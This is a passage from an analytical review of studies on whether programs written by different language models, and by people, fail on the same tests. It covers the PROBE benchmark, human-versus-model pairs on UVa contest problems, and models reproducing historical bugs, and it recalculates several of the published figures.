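The problems are contest puzzles from PROBE, a benchmark based on IBM's Project CodeNet collection. Nogueira and colleagues judged each problem's difficulty using the 150 model-written programs PROBE already contained for it. They kept a problem only if at least half of these programs passed a third of its tests and no more than half passed 95%. The human solutions also had to average at least 50 lines.

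They then wrote new tests for the chosen problems and took the expected outputs from human solutions. On average, the tests ran 96.7% of the lines in a sample of those solutions and caught 86.1% of the small errors that a tool inserted into them.

The twelve models range from small open ones, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, to GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, for a total of 201,600 programs. The languages were Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The three prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution.

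Of these programs, 40.8% failed at least one of three basic tests and were excluded, and 40.2% passed every test. The remaining 19.0%, about 38,000 programs, passed the basic tests but failed at least one later test. The failure scores describe only this last group.

GPT-OSS wrote fully correct programs 80.0% of the time, DeepSeek-v3.2 78.9%, GPT-4.1-mini 71.2%, Claude 4.5 Haiku 60.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6%, while the weakest models did so less than 30% of the time. The paper describes these as shares of the programs that passed the filter, but its figures for the five languages average 40.2%, so the model percentages must be shares of all the programs requested.

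The models had no chance to correct their programs. *PROBE* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports that feedback such as compiler messages helped models produce correct programs much more often, through small local changes that kept the code's structure. A coding agent would therefore probably have fixed some of the discarded programs, but it might not have replaced a bad algorithm.

### Different code, same failed tests

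Nogueira and colleagues measured structural diversity with CodeBLEU, which rates the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1. It compares their wording, syntax and data flow, with most of the weight on the last two. In C++, pairs of programs from the same model averaged 0.76, and pairs from different models averaged 0.55. Same-model similarity varied, averaging 0.88 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen2.5. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions.

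The failures varied less than the code. The table gives the average pairwise score, Z, which is 0 when failures overlap as much as expected by chance. The last column is Z divided by its maximum (3 for ordinary tests, about 4.4 for edge cases), which approximates φ.

| Programs compared | Score | Approximate φ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary tests | 2.04 | 0.68 |
| Both in Python | 2.34 | 0.78 |
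| One in Python, one in Java | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| All pairs, edge cases | 3.39 | 0.77 |

The fourth row shows the least correlated pair of models, and the fifth shows the most correlated. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did. Ten tests are too few to detect every overlap, because two programs that each fail only one test can easily fail the same one by chance.

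Failures do become more aligned on edge cases, as Nogueira and colleagues conclude, but by less than the increase in the score implies. Even if φ had stayed at 0.68, the larger number of edge-case tests would have raised the score from 2.04 to about 3.0.

The choice of model had the largest effect. The correlation between two programs was higher when they came from the same model, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. The difference was only 0.03 for prompts and fell in between for language. Even the effect of the model is small compared with the overall correlation. The mean for all pairs is 2.04, so pairs from different models must average at least 1.68, and switching to a second model at random leaves most of the overlap.

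### What a vote gained

Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote among three versions and 0.91 for a vote among five. Redundancy effectiveness, the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if versions failed independently, was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. Independent failures would therefore have raised reliability to roughly 0.93 and 0.95.

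| Source of the versions | Three versions: reliability | Effectiveness | Five versions: reliability | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| One prompt | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two or more prompts | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

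Groups from one model look more reliable than mixed groups because more of the strong models' programs passed the filter, so those models account for more of the single-model groups. But single-model groups gain less from voting. All twelve models had higher effectiveness at three versions when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves.

GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, also had the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. At the other extreme, a vote among five versions from Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the average version alone.

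The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. This objection to voting is stronger here than it was for the student programs, because a buyer can learn from earlier problems which language model is usually best. However, the comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage. Three versions from two models must include at least two from the same model, and five must include at least three, so one model's habitual mistake can form a majority without the other model. A vote among three strong models, with one version from each, would be a fairer test.

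The figure of 0.88 is also inconsistent with the paper's other results. Of all the programs requested, 19.0% passed the filter and then failed a later test. They must be a larger share of the programs that passed the filter, so the average reliability, as the paper defines it, cannot exceed 0.81. Dividing the 40.2% of programs that passed the filter and every later test by the 59.2% that passed the filter gives 0.68. The 0.88 might be the average share of tests passed, or the voting analysis might have used a different selection of programs. Until someone recalculates it from the public data, the differences between one model and several are more trustworthy than the absolute reliabilities.

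### One mistake, sixteen failure patterns

Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand to find out why they failed. The programs came from fifteen problems, mostly those with the highest and lowest overlap in failures.

Where the overlap was high, the cause was usually obvious. In one problem, a program can calculate the answer in a fixed number of steps, but many programs instead repeated a step K times, where K is a number in the input. Both methods give the same answer, but if K is in the trillions, the repetition takes too long and the program runs out of time. Every program that works this way fails on the same large inputs. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

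In another problem, many programs reserved a large block of memory on the stack, a small area for temporary values. The stack overflowed, and the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. Both faults depend on the contest's limits on time and memory. Someone who runs such a program only on small inputs might not see a failure for years, so these coincidences may matter less in practice than an error in geometry.

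Low overlap was harder to interpret. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on their positions. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Half of the 34 came from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

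A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a program must decide whether the marked cells of a four-by-four grid form a single patch. Program A answers yes if at least eight cells are marked, and program B answers yes if at least five are. Both count the marked cells instead of checking their positions.

| Marked cells | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in one patch | Yes | Wrong | Right |
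| Six in two patches | No | Right | Wrong |
| Ten in two patches | No | Wrong | Wrong |

A and B never fail together on grids like the first two, so a correct third program would always win the vote there. They always fail together on grids like the last. The measured overlap therefore depends on how many grids of each kind the tests contain.

Nogueira and colleagues call this an "illusion of diversity". The phrase fairly describes the reasoning behind the programs, but a vote compares outputs, and two programs with the same misconception can still correct each other if it makes them fail on different inputs. The number of separate causes also depends on how broadly the reader defines a cause. "Ignores the layout" covers many different programs, and a reader with a narrower definition might count A's and B's thresholds as two faults.

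### How much unequal difficulty could explain

If five of the ten ordinary tests are so easy that no program fails them, two unrelated programs that each fail four of the other five at random will score 2.0 on average. Nogueira and colleagues observed almost exactly this average, so unequal difficulty could in principle explain all of it.

The method of choosing problems makes this more likely because it tends to select problems with both easy and hard tests. The filter then removed programs that failed basic tests, so the remaining failures are concentrated on the harder tests.

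However, some inputs are difficult because many programs share a fault. Large values of K, for example, are hard because so many programs repeat the same slow step. Difficulty also does not easily explain why failures overlap more among programs from the same model than among programs from different models, since all the programs face the same tests.

The question can also strongly affect errors in tasks other than programming. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. It finds almost no correlation between the errors of two answers from the same model (from −0.010 to +0.032) after subtracting the average error for the question and the run. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Eckhardt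 and Lee's theory describes this pattern.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly separated the causes. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, none of which involved writing code. To account for questions with an especially tempting wrong answer, they used the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong models would agree on each question. Agreement still exceeded this baseline. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), the excess averaged 0.17 for the models whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing differed most. But the baseline does not account for some questions being harder than others, so difficulty may explain part of the excess.

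The choice of test inputs could also have raised the overlap. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which test suites written by language models concentrated on typical model errors and largely left out the more varied errors that people make. If GPT-5-mini's scripts did the same here, the tests would have caught the models' common mistakes but missed some unusual ones, making the programs look more alike than they are.

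### Do stronger models fail together less?

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but studies of other tasks have found the opposite. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more they agreed, even after accounting for whether the same company had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

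Unlike the other measure, Kim and colleagues' covers only cases where both models are wrong. It is the rate at which the models give the same answer in those cases, and it can rise while they fail together less often. For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions with three wrong answers each, and every model picks the same wrong answer on 50 of them. On the other 950, weak models err at random half the time and strong models a tenth of the time.

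| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 288 questions | 129 | 45% |
| Two strong models | 60 questions | 53 | 89% |

The strong models fail together on far fewer questions, but a vote would miss almost all of their remaining joint failures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to the truth.

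Nogueira and colleagues compare which tests programs fail within one problem, not the wrong outputs themselves, whereas the multiple-choice studies compare separate questions. If two strong models solved the same 204 problems and failed on the same 20, the failure score would measure only whether their faulty programs for those 20 problems failed the same tests, not the overlap in which problems they failed. The finding that stronger models are less correlated is therefore weak evidence about whether they fail on the same problems.

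It also comes from much less data than the overall averages. If GPT-OSS's reliability of 0.98 is right, only about 2% of its roughly 38,000 programs that passed the filter had a fault. Those few hundred programs may come from unusually hard problems. Pairs of weak models have far more failures to compare, on a wider range of problems.

Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models overlap less with others because they avoid simple errors, such as the slow algorithm. But a later paper by three of the same researchers, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), studied 86,726 programs that did not compile or that crashed, and found that even the largest of seven models frequently made simple mistakes. Both results can be true, since the three-test filter would have removed every program that did not compile.

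### Related results and newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on code, but some related experiments support parts of the result. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested voting among programs from four models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The vote selected a program from the largest group with identical outputs. The selected program was correct on 90.9% of tasks, compared with 93.3% for the best model alone. On 147 tasks, all four programs behaved identically on a shared set of inputs, and the selected program passed the final tests on 95.2% of these. The remaining tasks, about seven, account for nearly half of the vote's 15 failures.

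Mixing models widens the range of problems that at least one of them can solve. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, gave ten small models 525 real bugs to repair. The best model repaired 112 and the ten together repaired 205. On 454 contest problems, the best model solved 155 and the ten together solved 185. Part of this gain comes from having ten times as many attempts. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues split ten attempts equally between two models, 17 of the 45 possible pairs repaired fewer bugs than the better model did with all ten. Giving attempts to a weak partner can therefore lose more repairs than its diversity adds, as Nogueira and colleagues also found.

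Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, observed that a single model often repeats the same wrong solution. They found that agreement among several models was a better guide to correctness than agreement among one model's attempts. This fits the low effectiveness of single-model votes.

The models in the main study are a poor sample of those available in late 2026. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones, partly because of cost, and several of the twelve were already old when the paper appeared. The problems date from 2021, so some models may also have been trained on solutions to them. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorized solutions would be correct and so would not enter the failure scores, but a model can also memorize a faulty or slow solution.

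They also argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because the specifications are clear and each problem has a single correct behaviour. By this argument, models that fail together on these problems are unlikely to fail independently on messier software. Clear specifications do remove one cause of shared faults. But short puzzles with strict time limits also leave little room for different approaches, and the researchers deliberately chose puzzles that models often get partly wrong. A larger program might give models more chances both to misread the same sentence and to make different mistakes, and we can't tell from these results which would matter more.

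More capable models would probably solve most of the 224 problems, leaving too few failures to compare. The coding agents in the Launch Interceptor experiment included several newer models. The agents shared one dominant mistake, which looks more like the multiple-choice results than the low overlap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the experiment covered only one problem.

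## How the failures of models and of people compare

Almeida and colleagues ran programs written by people and by language models on the same tests, which neither of the two previous experiments did. They measured how much a second program helps in a 1-out-of-2 system. The models' failures overlapped less than people's on one problem and more on another. The study's most striking figures come from pools with only one, two or three faulty programs left.

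### Three contest problems

The problems come from the UVa Online Judge, a website that sets programming puzzles and checks the answers automatically.

- 3n+1 supplies two numbers, i and j. For every whole number from one to the other, the program repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The answer is the length of the longest such sequence.
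- Factors and Factorials supplies a number N from 2 to 100 and asks how many times each prime number divides N factorial. The program must print the counts in columns of fixed width.
- Factovisors supplies two numbers and asks whether one divides the factorial of the other.

The human programs date from before people routinely used language models. For each person and language, the researchers kept the first program that passed at least one test. The 14 models, like the people, wrote in C, C++, Java and Pascal. Judging by the totals, nine of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and five were commercial. The researchers ran each program on 5,000 tests, except for Factors and Factorials, where they used all 99 possible inputs.

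| Problem | Written by | Collected | Kept | Kept programs that never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | People | 95,659 | 15,295 | 52% |
| | Open-weight models | 18,000 | 11,933 | 49% |
| | Commercial models | 6,800 | 5,919 | 96% |
| Factors and Factorials | People | 11,158 | 2,840 | 74% |
| | Open-weight models | 18,000 | 2,141 | 32% |
| | Commercial models | 6,800 | 4,244 | 12% |
| Factovisors | People | 5,209 | 935 | 59% |
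| | Open-weight models | 18,000 | 10,881 | 16% |
| | Commercial models | 6,800 | 5,382 | 76% |

The rule for keeping programs slightly favored people. If a person's first program failed every test, they could submit another after the website rejected it, and the researchers kept the later one. The models got no such feedback in the main analysis. Almeida and colleagues tried letting the models correct their programs and report that this did not materially change the trends.

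### The gain from a second program

The improvement ratio, R, is the inverse of the probability that the second program fails on an input where the first has failed. An R of 200 means that the second program fails once in every 200 failures of the first. If the programs failed independently, R would equal 1/PFD.

To compare people and models at the same reliability, the researchers discarded the worst programs from each pool until the average PFD fell to a chosen level.

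| Problem | Average PFD | R, two programs by people | R, two programs by models | R if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| 3n+1 | 10⁻⁷ | about 1,900 | about 11,500 | 10,000,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 10⁻⁵ | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁶ | 330 | 657 | 1,000,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁷ | none | 3,532 | 10,000,000 |

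Almeida and colleagues conclude that model programs fail together more often than independence predicts, but less often than human programs do, particularly on 3n+1 and Factovisors. The first row is good evidence for this on 3n+1. When one human program fails, the other also fails about 1 time in 168, compared with 1 in 3,345 for the models. The Factovisors results are mixed, with people ahead at 10⁻⁵ and models ahead at 10⁻⁶.

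### A ceiling on R

Most of the other rows tell us little about correlation, because R cannot exceed the number of programs in the pool. Suppose that a pool has N programs, that they fail F times in total over all the tests, and that c programs fail on a given test. From the definition of R,

R = N × F / (sum of c² over all tests)

The sum of c is F, and c² is never less than c, so F / (sum of c²) is at most 1 and R is at most N. R equals N when no two programs in the pool fail on the same test. In that case, joint failures occur only when the same program is drawn twice.

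The models' R of about 11,500 on 3n+1 is therefore as high as it could be with this many programs. The pool contained 11,503 perfect programs and at least one faulty one. Independence would give 10 million, which a pool of this size could not reach.

We can work out what the other pools probably contained by finding a few faulty programs that reproduce the published R.

| Pool | PFD | R | Perfect programs | Faulty programs that would give this R |
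|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, models, C++ only | 10⁻⁷ | 3,850 | 3,848 | Two, failing on different tests |
| 3n+1, people, C++ only | 10⁻⁷ | 1,427 | 2,853 | Two, failing on the same test |
| Factors and Factorials, people | 10⁻⁵ | 2,093 | 2,091 | Two, failing on different tests |
| Factors and Factorials, models | 10⁻⁵ | 1,206 | 1,205 | One |
| Factovisors, people | 10⁻⁶ | 330 | 547 | Three, two of them failing on the same test |
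| Factovisors, models | 10⁻⁷ | 3,532 | 5,884 | Three, two of them failing on the same test |

In the last row, for example, the pool would have 5,887 programs, of which three fail on one test each. F is 3, and the sum of c² is 2² + 1² = 5, so R is 5,887 × 3/5 = 3,532. The average PFD would be 3/(5,000 × 5,887), or 1.02 in 10 million, which also fits. The same pattern among 550 human-written programs gives an R of exactly 330 at a PFD of about one in a million. This is a reconstruction, but it matches so many figures that the agreement is unlikely to be by chance.

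On Factors and Factorials, people do better than models at 10⁻⁵ only because their pool had 2,091 perfect programs and the models' pool had 1,205. No two different programs in either pool failed on the same test. With twice as many model programs, the models' R would probably have roughly doubled and passed the human figure. Copying would raise R in a similar way. Van der Meulen ran a plagiarism detector on submissions to the same website and found copying, mostly of correct programs. On some problems, copies made up about 10% of the correct programs. He expected this to matter little, which is true for average failure rates but not for R at this end of the graph.

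Pool size also explains why there is no human figure for Factovisors at 10⁻⁷. With 5,000 tests and 547 perfect programs, the lowest average PFD above zero is 1/(5,000 × 548), or 3.6 in 10 million. Reaching 10⁻⁷ would take about 2,000 programs, and the human pool had only 935 before the researchers discarded any. Almeida and colleagues say instead that people did not produce enough highly reliable programs, but the 547 perfect programs could not have been any more reliable.

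The differences at 10⁻⁴ on 3n+1 and 10⁻⁵ on Factovisors are more meaningful, because in each case at least one of the two figures is well below its ceiling. For any given failure on Factovisors, an average of about 50 of the models' programs fail on the same input. The failures of the human programs left at the same PFD overlap less.

### What each group finds hard

Almeida and colleagues also calculated, for each test, the share of programs that fail it among those written by people, by open-weight models and by commercial models. Each share estimates the difficulty function for that population. They call a test hard if more than 20% of programs fail it, medium if 5% to 20% do, and low difficulty if fewer than 5% do.

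In 3n+1, people found 3,725 of the 5,000 tests hard, and so did the open-weight models. About 43% of the human programs failed on these tests, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. No test was hard for the commercial models.

One mistake, assuming that the first number, i, is no larger than the second, j, probably explains nearly all of these hard tests. The puzzle does not say whether the smaller number comes first. A program that counts upwards from i to j works on the input 1, 10, but on the input 10, 1 it never starts counting and may report a longest sequence of 0. If the tests consist of every pair with i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, then i is greater than j in exactly 3,725 of them. This explanation is an inference from the matching numbers and does not appear in Almeida and colleagues' paper, but van der Meulen's analysis of older submissions to the same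 puzzle supports it. He found that the most common mistake was failing to swap the two numbers, which affected a third of first submissions in the groups he classified.

The swap mistake hardly affects the reliable end of the curves. A program with it fails about 75% of the tests, so the researchers discard it early. At an average PFD of 10⁻⁴, a pool of about 8,000 human programs has about 4,000 failures, and a single program with the swap mistake would cause 3,725 of them. The remaining mistakes are rarer. For instance, some programs check whether the sequence has reached 1 only after taking a step. Starting from 1, they go through 4 and 2 before returning to 1, so they give a length of 4 instead of 1. The final answer is wrong only for the inputs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), because every wider range that includes 1 also includes a number with a longer sequence.

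The human and model curves for 3n+1 therefore compare how often uncommon mistakes coincide. They leave out the swap, the mistake that people and open-weight models most often share. Someone using two untested programs would be more concerned about that mistake.

Factors and Factorials reverses the order. Of its 99 tests, 81 were of medium difficulty for people and 14 were of low difficulty, while all 99 were hard for open-weight models and 98 were hard for commercial models. More than 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were partly wrong. Almeida and colleagues suspect the output format is the cause. In van der Meulen's earlier work on 3n+1, the tests compared only the numbers in the output, ignoring stray commas and short pieces of text. Grading Factors and Factorials that way would show whether the models had any trouble with the arithmetic. Without such a check, this problem is poor evidence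 about how models and people reason, although a wrong layout can break a real system that reads the output.

On Factovisors, 3,926 tests were of medium difficulty for people, 4,128 were of low difficulty for commercial models, and 4,982 were hard for open-weight models. The failure rates of people and models on individual tests were also much less closely related than on 3n+1. The answer to each test is yes or no, so a badly wrong program will still be right on many tests.

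These results do not support treating models as a single population. On 3n+1, the open-weight models had trouble with the same inputs as people, while the commercial models mostly handled those inputs correctly. On Factors and Factorials, both kinds of model failed where people succeeded. Where a program fails depends at least as much on the problem and the particular model as on whether a person or a model wrote it.

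### One program by a person and one by a model

Almeida and colleagues' main recommendation is to pair a program written by a person with one written by a model. In the pools they matched for reliability, these mixed pairs usually did better than two programs from the same source.

| Problem and average PFD | Two by people | Two by models | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
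| Factovisors, 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Littlewood and Miller's theory guarantees only that a mixed pair fails no more often than the average of the two unmixed kinds, but here it fails less often than either kind. Drawing two programs at random from a single pool of all the programs gives a much lower R of 561 on 3n+1 at 10⁻⁴, because both programs may then come from people.

Part of the mixed pairs' advantage on 3n+1 is an artefact of the calculation, because a pair drawn from one pool occasionally contains the same program twice, which a mixed pair never does. If the models' pairs had to contain two different programs, their R would rise from 3,345 to between 4,100 and 4,700, depending on the exact size of the pool. The mixed pairs would still be better, but by about 35% to 55% instead of 90%.

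On Factovisors, human programs failed together with commercial models' programs much less often than with open-weight models' programs. R at 10⁻⁵ was 1,251 for pairs of a human and a commercial-model program and 167 for pairs of a human and an open-weight-model program, which is lower than the 212 for two human programs. R would be 100,000 in every case if failures were independent, so even the human and commercial-model pairs failed together about 80 times as often as independent programs would.

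In some 3n+1 pools, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues call this negative correlation, which is correct for those pools. The extreme case is the "deceptive" R of over 2.9 million for human and open-weight programs at a PFD of 10⁻⁵. Their explanation is that the open-weight models fail so often, and so randomly, that their failures rarely coincide with a person's, and almost all of the pair's reliability comes from the human program.

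Frequent random failures in the open-weight programs do not explain the high R. If the pools were matched as the researchers describe for programming languages, the open-weight programs left at this point are as reliable as the human ones. Even if the pools were not matched, random failures could not produce such a high R, because they can raise it no higher than the independence figure. Suppose that the model's program fails at random on 30% of inputs and the human's on one in 100,000. The pair then fails on 30% of the inputs on which the human program fails, so it is only about three times better than the human program alone, though 100,000 times better than the model's. The explanation also conflicts with the finding that people and open-weight models struggle with the same tests in 3n+1.

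A likelier reason is that hardly any failures were left to coincide. Pools of about 8,000 human and 5,900 open-weight programs form about 47 million pairs. If only one pair failed together, on one of the 5,000 tests, R would be about 2.4 million. A figure of 2.9 million therefore means roughly one joint failure, and a second would have halved it. Independence predicts about 24 joint failures, but a single faulty program can fail on hundreds of tests, so a handful of programs with different mistakes could explain the gap.

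The results are very different for pools from which no programs were discarded. In their temperature experiment, Almeida and colleagues paired human programs with all the model programs they had kept for each temperature. R was about 2.34 for 3n+1, 8.20 for Factors and Factorials and 15.20 for Factovisors. If R here is the model program's PFD divided by the pair's, then 1/R is the share of human programs that fail on tests that a model's program has failed. For 3n+1 this is 43%, the same as the human failure rate on the 3,725 hard tests, which suggests that most of the models' failures were on those tests too. The published failure rates put the average human PFD between 0.32 and 0.37, so R would be between 2.7 and 3.1 if failures were independent. The measured value of 2.34 is lower, so the failures of human and model programs as first written were positively correlated. The correlation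 turned negative only after the researchers had removed most of the faulty programs.

### Changing the language or the temperature

Almeida and colleagues call programming language a catalyst for diversity. Their best example pairs a C++ program with a Java program, both written by models, for the 3n+1 problem. At a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵, R is 44,378, more than twice the 20,000 expected under independence, which makes this another case of negative correlation. The equivalent human pair gives 193, and two model programs from the general pool give 4,790.

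| Problem | Languages | Average PFD | People | Models | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | C++ and Java | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 193 | 44,378 | 20,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | C and Java | 10⁻⁴ | none | 1,362 | 10,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | C and C++ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 282 | none | 20,000 |
| Factovisors | C++ and Java | 10⁻⁴ | 817 | 349 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | C++ and Java | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 2,151 | 2,000,000 |

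The comparison with the general pool is unfair at this level of reliability because R for a single pool cannot exceed its number of programs, which is at most 17,852 for the models on 3n+1. R for pairs from two separate pools has no such limit, and it is infinite if the faulty programs in the two pools never fail on the same test.

Some of the human figures also come from very few programs. Only 42 Java programs by people were kept for Factovisors, and 12 were perfect. A pool with an average PFD of 10⁻⁴ would contain those 12 and some faulty programs with at most about a dozen failures between them, so the R of 817 depends on where those few failures happened to fall. Factors and Factorials had 33 perfect Java programs by people, too few for any pool with a faulty program to average as low as 10⁻⁴.

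Models wrote poor Pascal, probably because their training data contained less of it. Of the 6,200 Pascal programs requested for 3n+1, 66% failed every test or did not run, compared with 15% of those in the other three languages. Using a second language helps only if the model can write reliable programs in it.

Programming language might well matter for some faults. Van der Meulen found that people writing in Pascal almost never made mistakes in a "for" loop, the instruction that repeats a step for each number in a range, while people writing in C and C++ made many. But he also found that mixing the three languages added little to the benefit of a second program. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) used another large collection of programs to test several ways of forcing two programs to differ. Some combinations did much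 better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains varied so much from problem to problem that they rejected simple rules such as "the more diversity the better". This fits the evidence on models, where language made almost no difference to the circle mistake in the Launch Interceptor programs and had a modest effect in the study by Nogueira and colleagues.

Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 and compared programs written at the same setting. On Factovisors, the number of programs that passed at least one test fell from 3,723 at 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. R for two model programs rose with temperature, reaching 4.73 on Factovisors and 3.51 on 3n+1, but stayed near 1.15 on Factors and Factorials.

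The researchers take the rise as proof that higher temperatures make programs fail on more varied inputs. That may be true, but R also rises when programs become more reliable. At high temperatures, the weakest models may produce so many broken programs that most of the surviving programs come from better models. R can be at most 3.3 when the PFD is 0.3 and at most 5 when it is 0.2, so a moderate change in which models wrote the surviving programs could explain the whole rise. A fair test would compare R with 1/PFD at each temperature, separately for each model.

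R for mixed pairs stayed at 2.34, 8.20 and 15.20 at every temperature. Almeida and colleagues interpret this as a fixed difference between human and machine reasoning that randomness cannot overcome. A simpler explanation is that, within each of the three problems, people's failure rate was nearly the same on most of the tests that the models failed (about 43%, 12% and 7%). R for mixed pairs will then stay the same unless temperature moves the models' failures to tests where people do much better or worse.

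### What old contest programs can stand for

The study has very many programs but only three problems, each about the size of one function in a larger program. 3n+1 appears to have one dominant trap, and the layout may have determined the result for Factors and Factorials. Conclusions about people and models therefore rest on a small number of separate mistakes.

The human programmers were probably mostly students, according to van der Meulen, and wrote their programs for fun. Their programs show what people wrote without AI, which will be hard to measure again. Campos (2026), who co-wrote the study, asks how much code people still write themselves in the June slides *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*. If a programmer now writes "the human version" with an AI assistant, both programs in the pair may contain the model's mistakes.

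The models had probably seen these puzzles before. Almeida and colleagues note that similar problems, solutions and discussions have been online for years, and van der Meulen remarked in 2008 that a solution to 3n+1 was easy to find. The commercial models may therefore have handled the swapped numbers correctly because they had read about the trap, and might miss a similar one in a new specification. Testing them on a new puzzle with this kind of unstated assumption would show whether they can notice such a trap without having read about it.

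Even if the results at very low PFDs are accurate, they do not describe a choice that an engineer would face. The researchers used the same 5,000 tests to select reliable programs and to calculate R. An engineer who had those tests and the correct answers could pick one of the thousands of programs that passed them all. A second program is useful against failures that the available tests miss, so a better experiment would select programs with one set of tests and measure their joint failures on another.

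## Where shared faults come from

Different authors may make the same mistake because the problem is hard, because the specification is unclear, because they learned from the same faulty code, or because one of them learned from the other. All four causes make programs fail on the same inputs, so a count of coincident failures cannot show which one is responsible. But the causes differ in which authors are likely to share a failure and in what would prevent it.

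### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Who should share the failures | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs are hard for any author | People and unrelated models, often through different mistakes | Better authors, or more tests on those inputs |
| The specification is ambiguous or silent | Everyone who reads it the same way, usually with matching wrong outputs | Rewording the unclear passage |
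| Models learned from the same faulty code | Models with that code in their training text, but not people who never saw it | New problems, or training text without the faulty code |
| One model descends from another | Related models, more than unrelated models of the same ability | Using unrelated models |

A company can derive one model from another by training the existing model further, or by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output. Either way, the new model can pick up a mistake from the existing one that is rare in public code.

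The causes can also combine. If a calendar rule is hard, many people will get it wrong in programs they publish. A model can learn the mistake from those programs and pass it to a second model through distillation.

### Old bugs repeated exactly

The most direct evidence of learned faults comes from asking models to complete code that a person once got wrong. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave the model all the code before the faulty line and compared the first line it wrote with both the faulty line and its later correction. In one case, a programmer had set up the variable iterator2 from the object p1 instead of p2, and GPT-3.5 wrote the same faulty line.

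The researchers compared the lines as text and did not run them. They set aside completions that resembled neither original and counted each of the rest as correct or buggy, depending on which original it resembled more. According to the paper, 44.44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug. The figure calculated from its results table is somewhat lower, at 39.8% if we pool the seven models' completions or 36.7% if we average the models' percentages. The seven models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now old.

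An identical line is stronger evidence of a common origin than a shared type of error. Programmers can read past the end of a list in many ways, so two programs that both do it need not have a common source. Two lines with the same method, variables and mistake are much less likely to be a coincidence, although short lines can more easily match by chance because they have few plausible alternatives. A model could also have written the iterator line without having seen the bug, by copying the pattern for the first iterator without changing the object.

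To measure how often models write an old bug they haven't memorized, we need bugs that are less likely to be in their training data. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with two of the models on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023.

| Model | Bugs | Completions identical to the old bug | Share of buggy completions that were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
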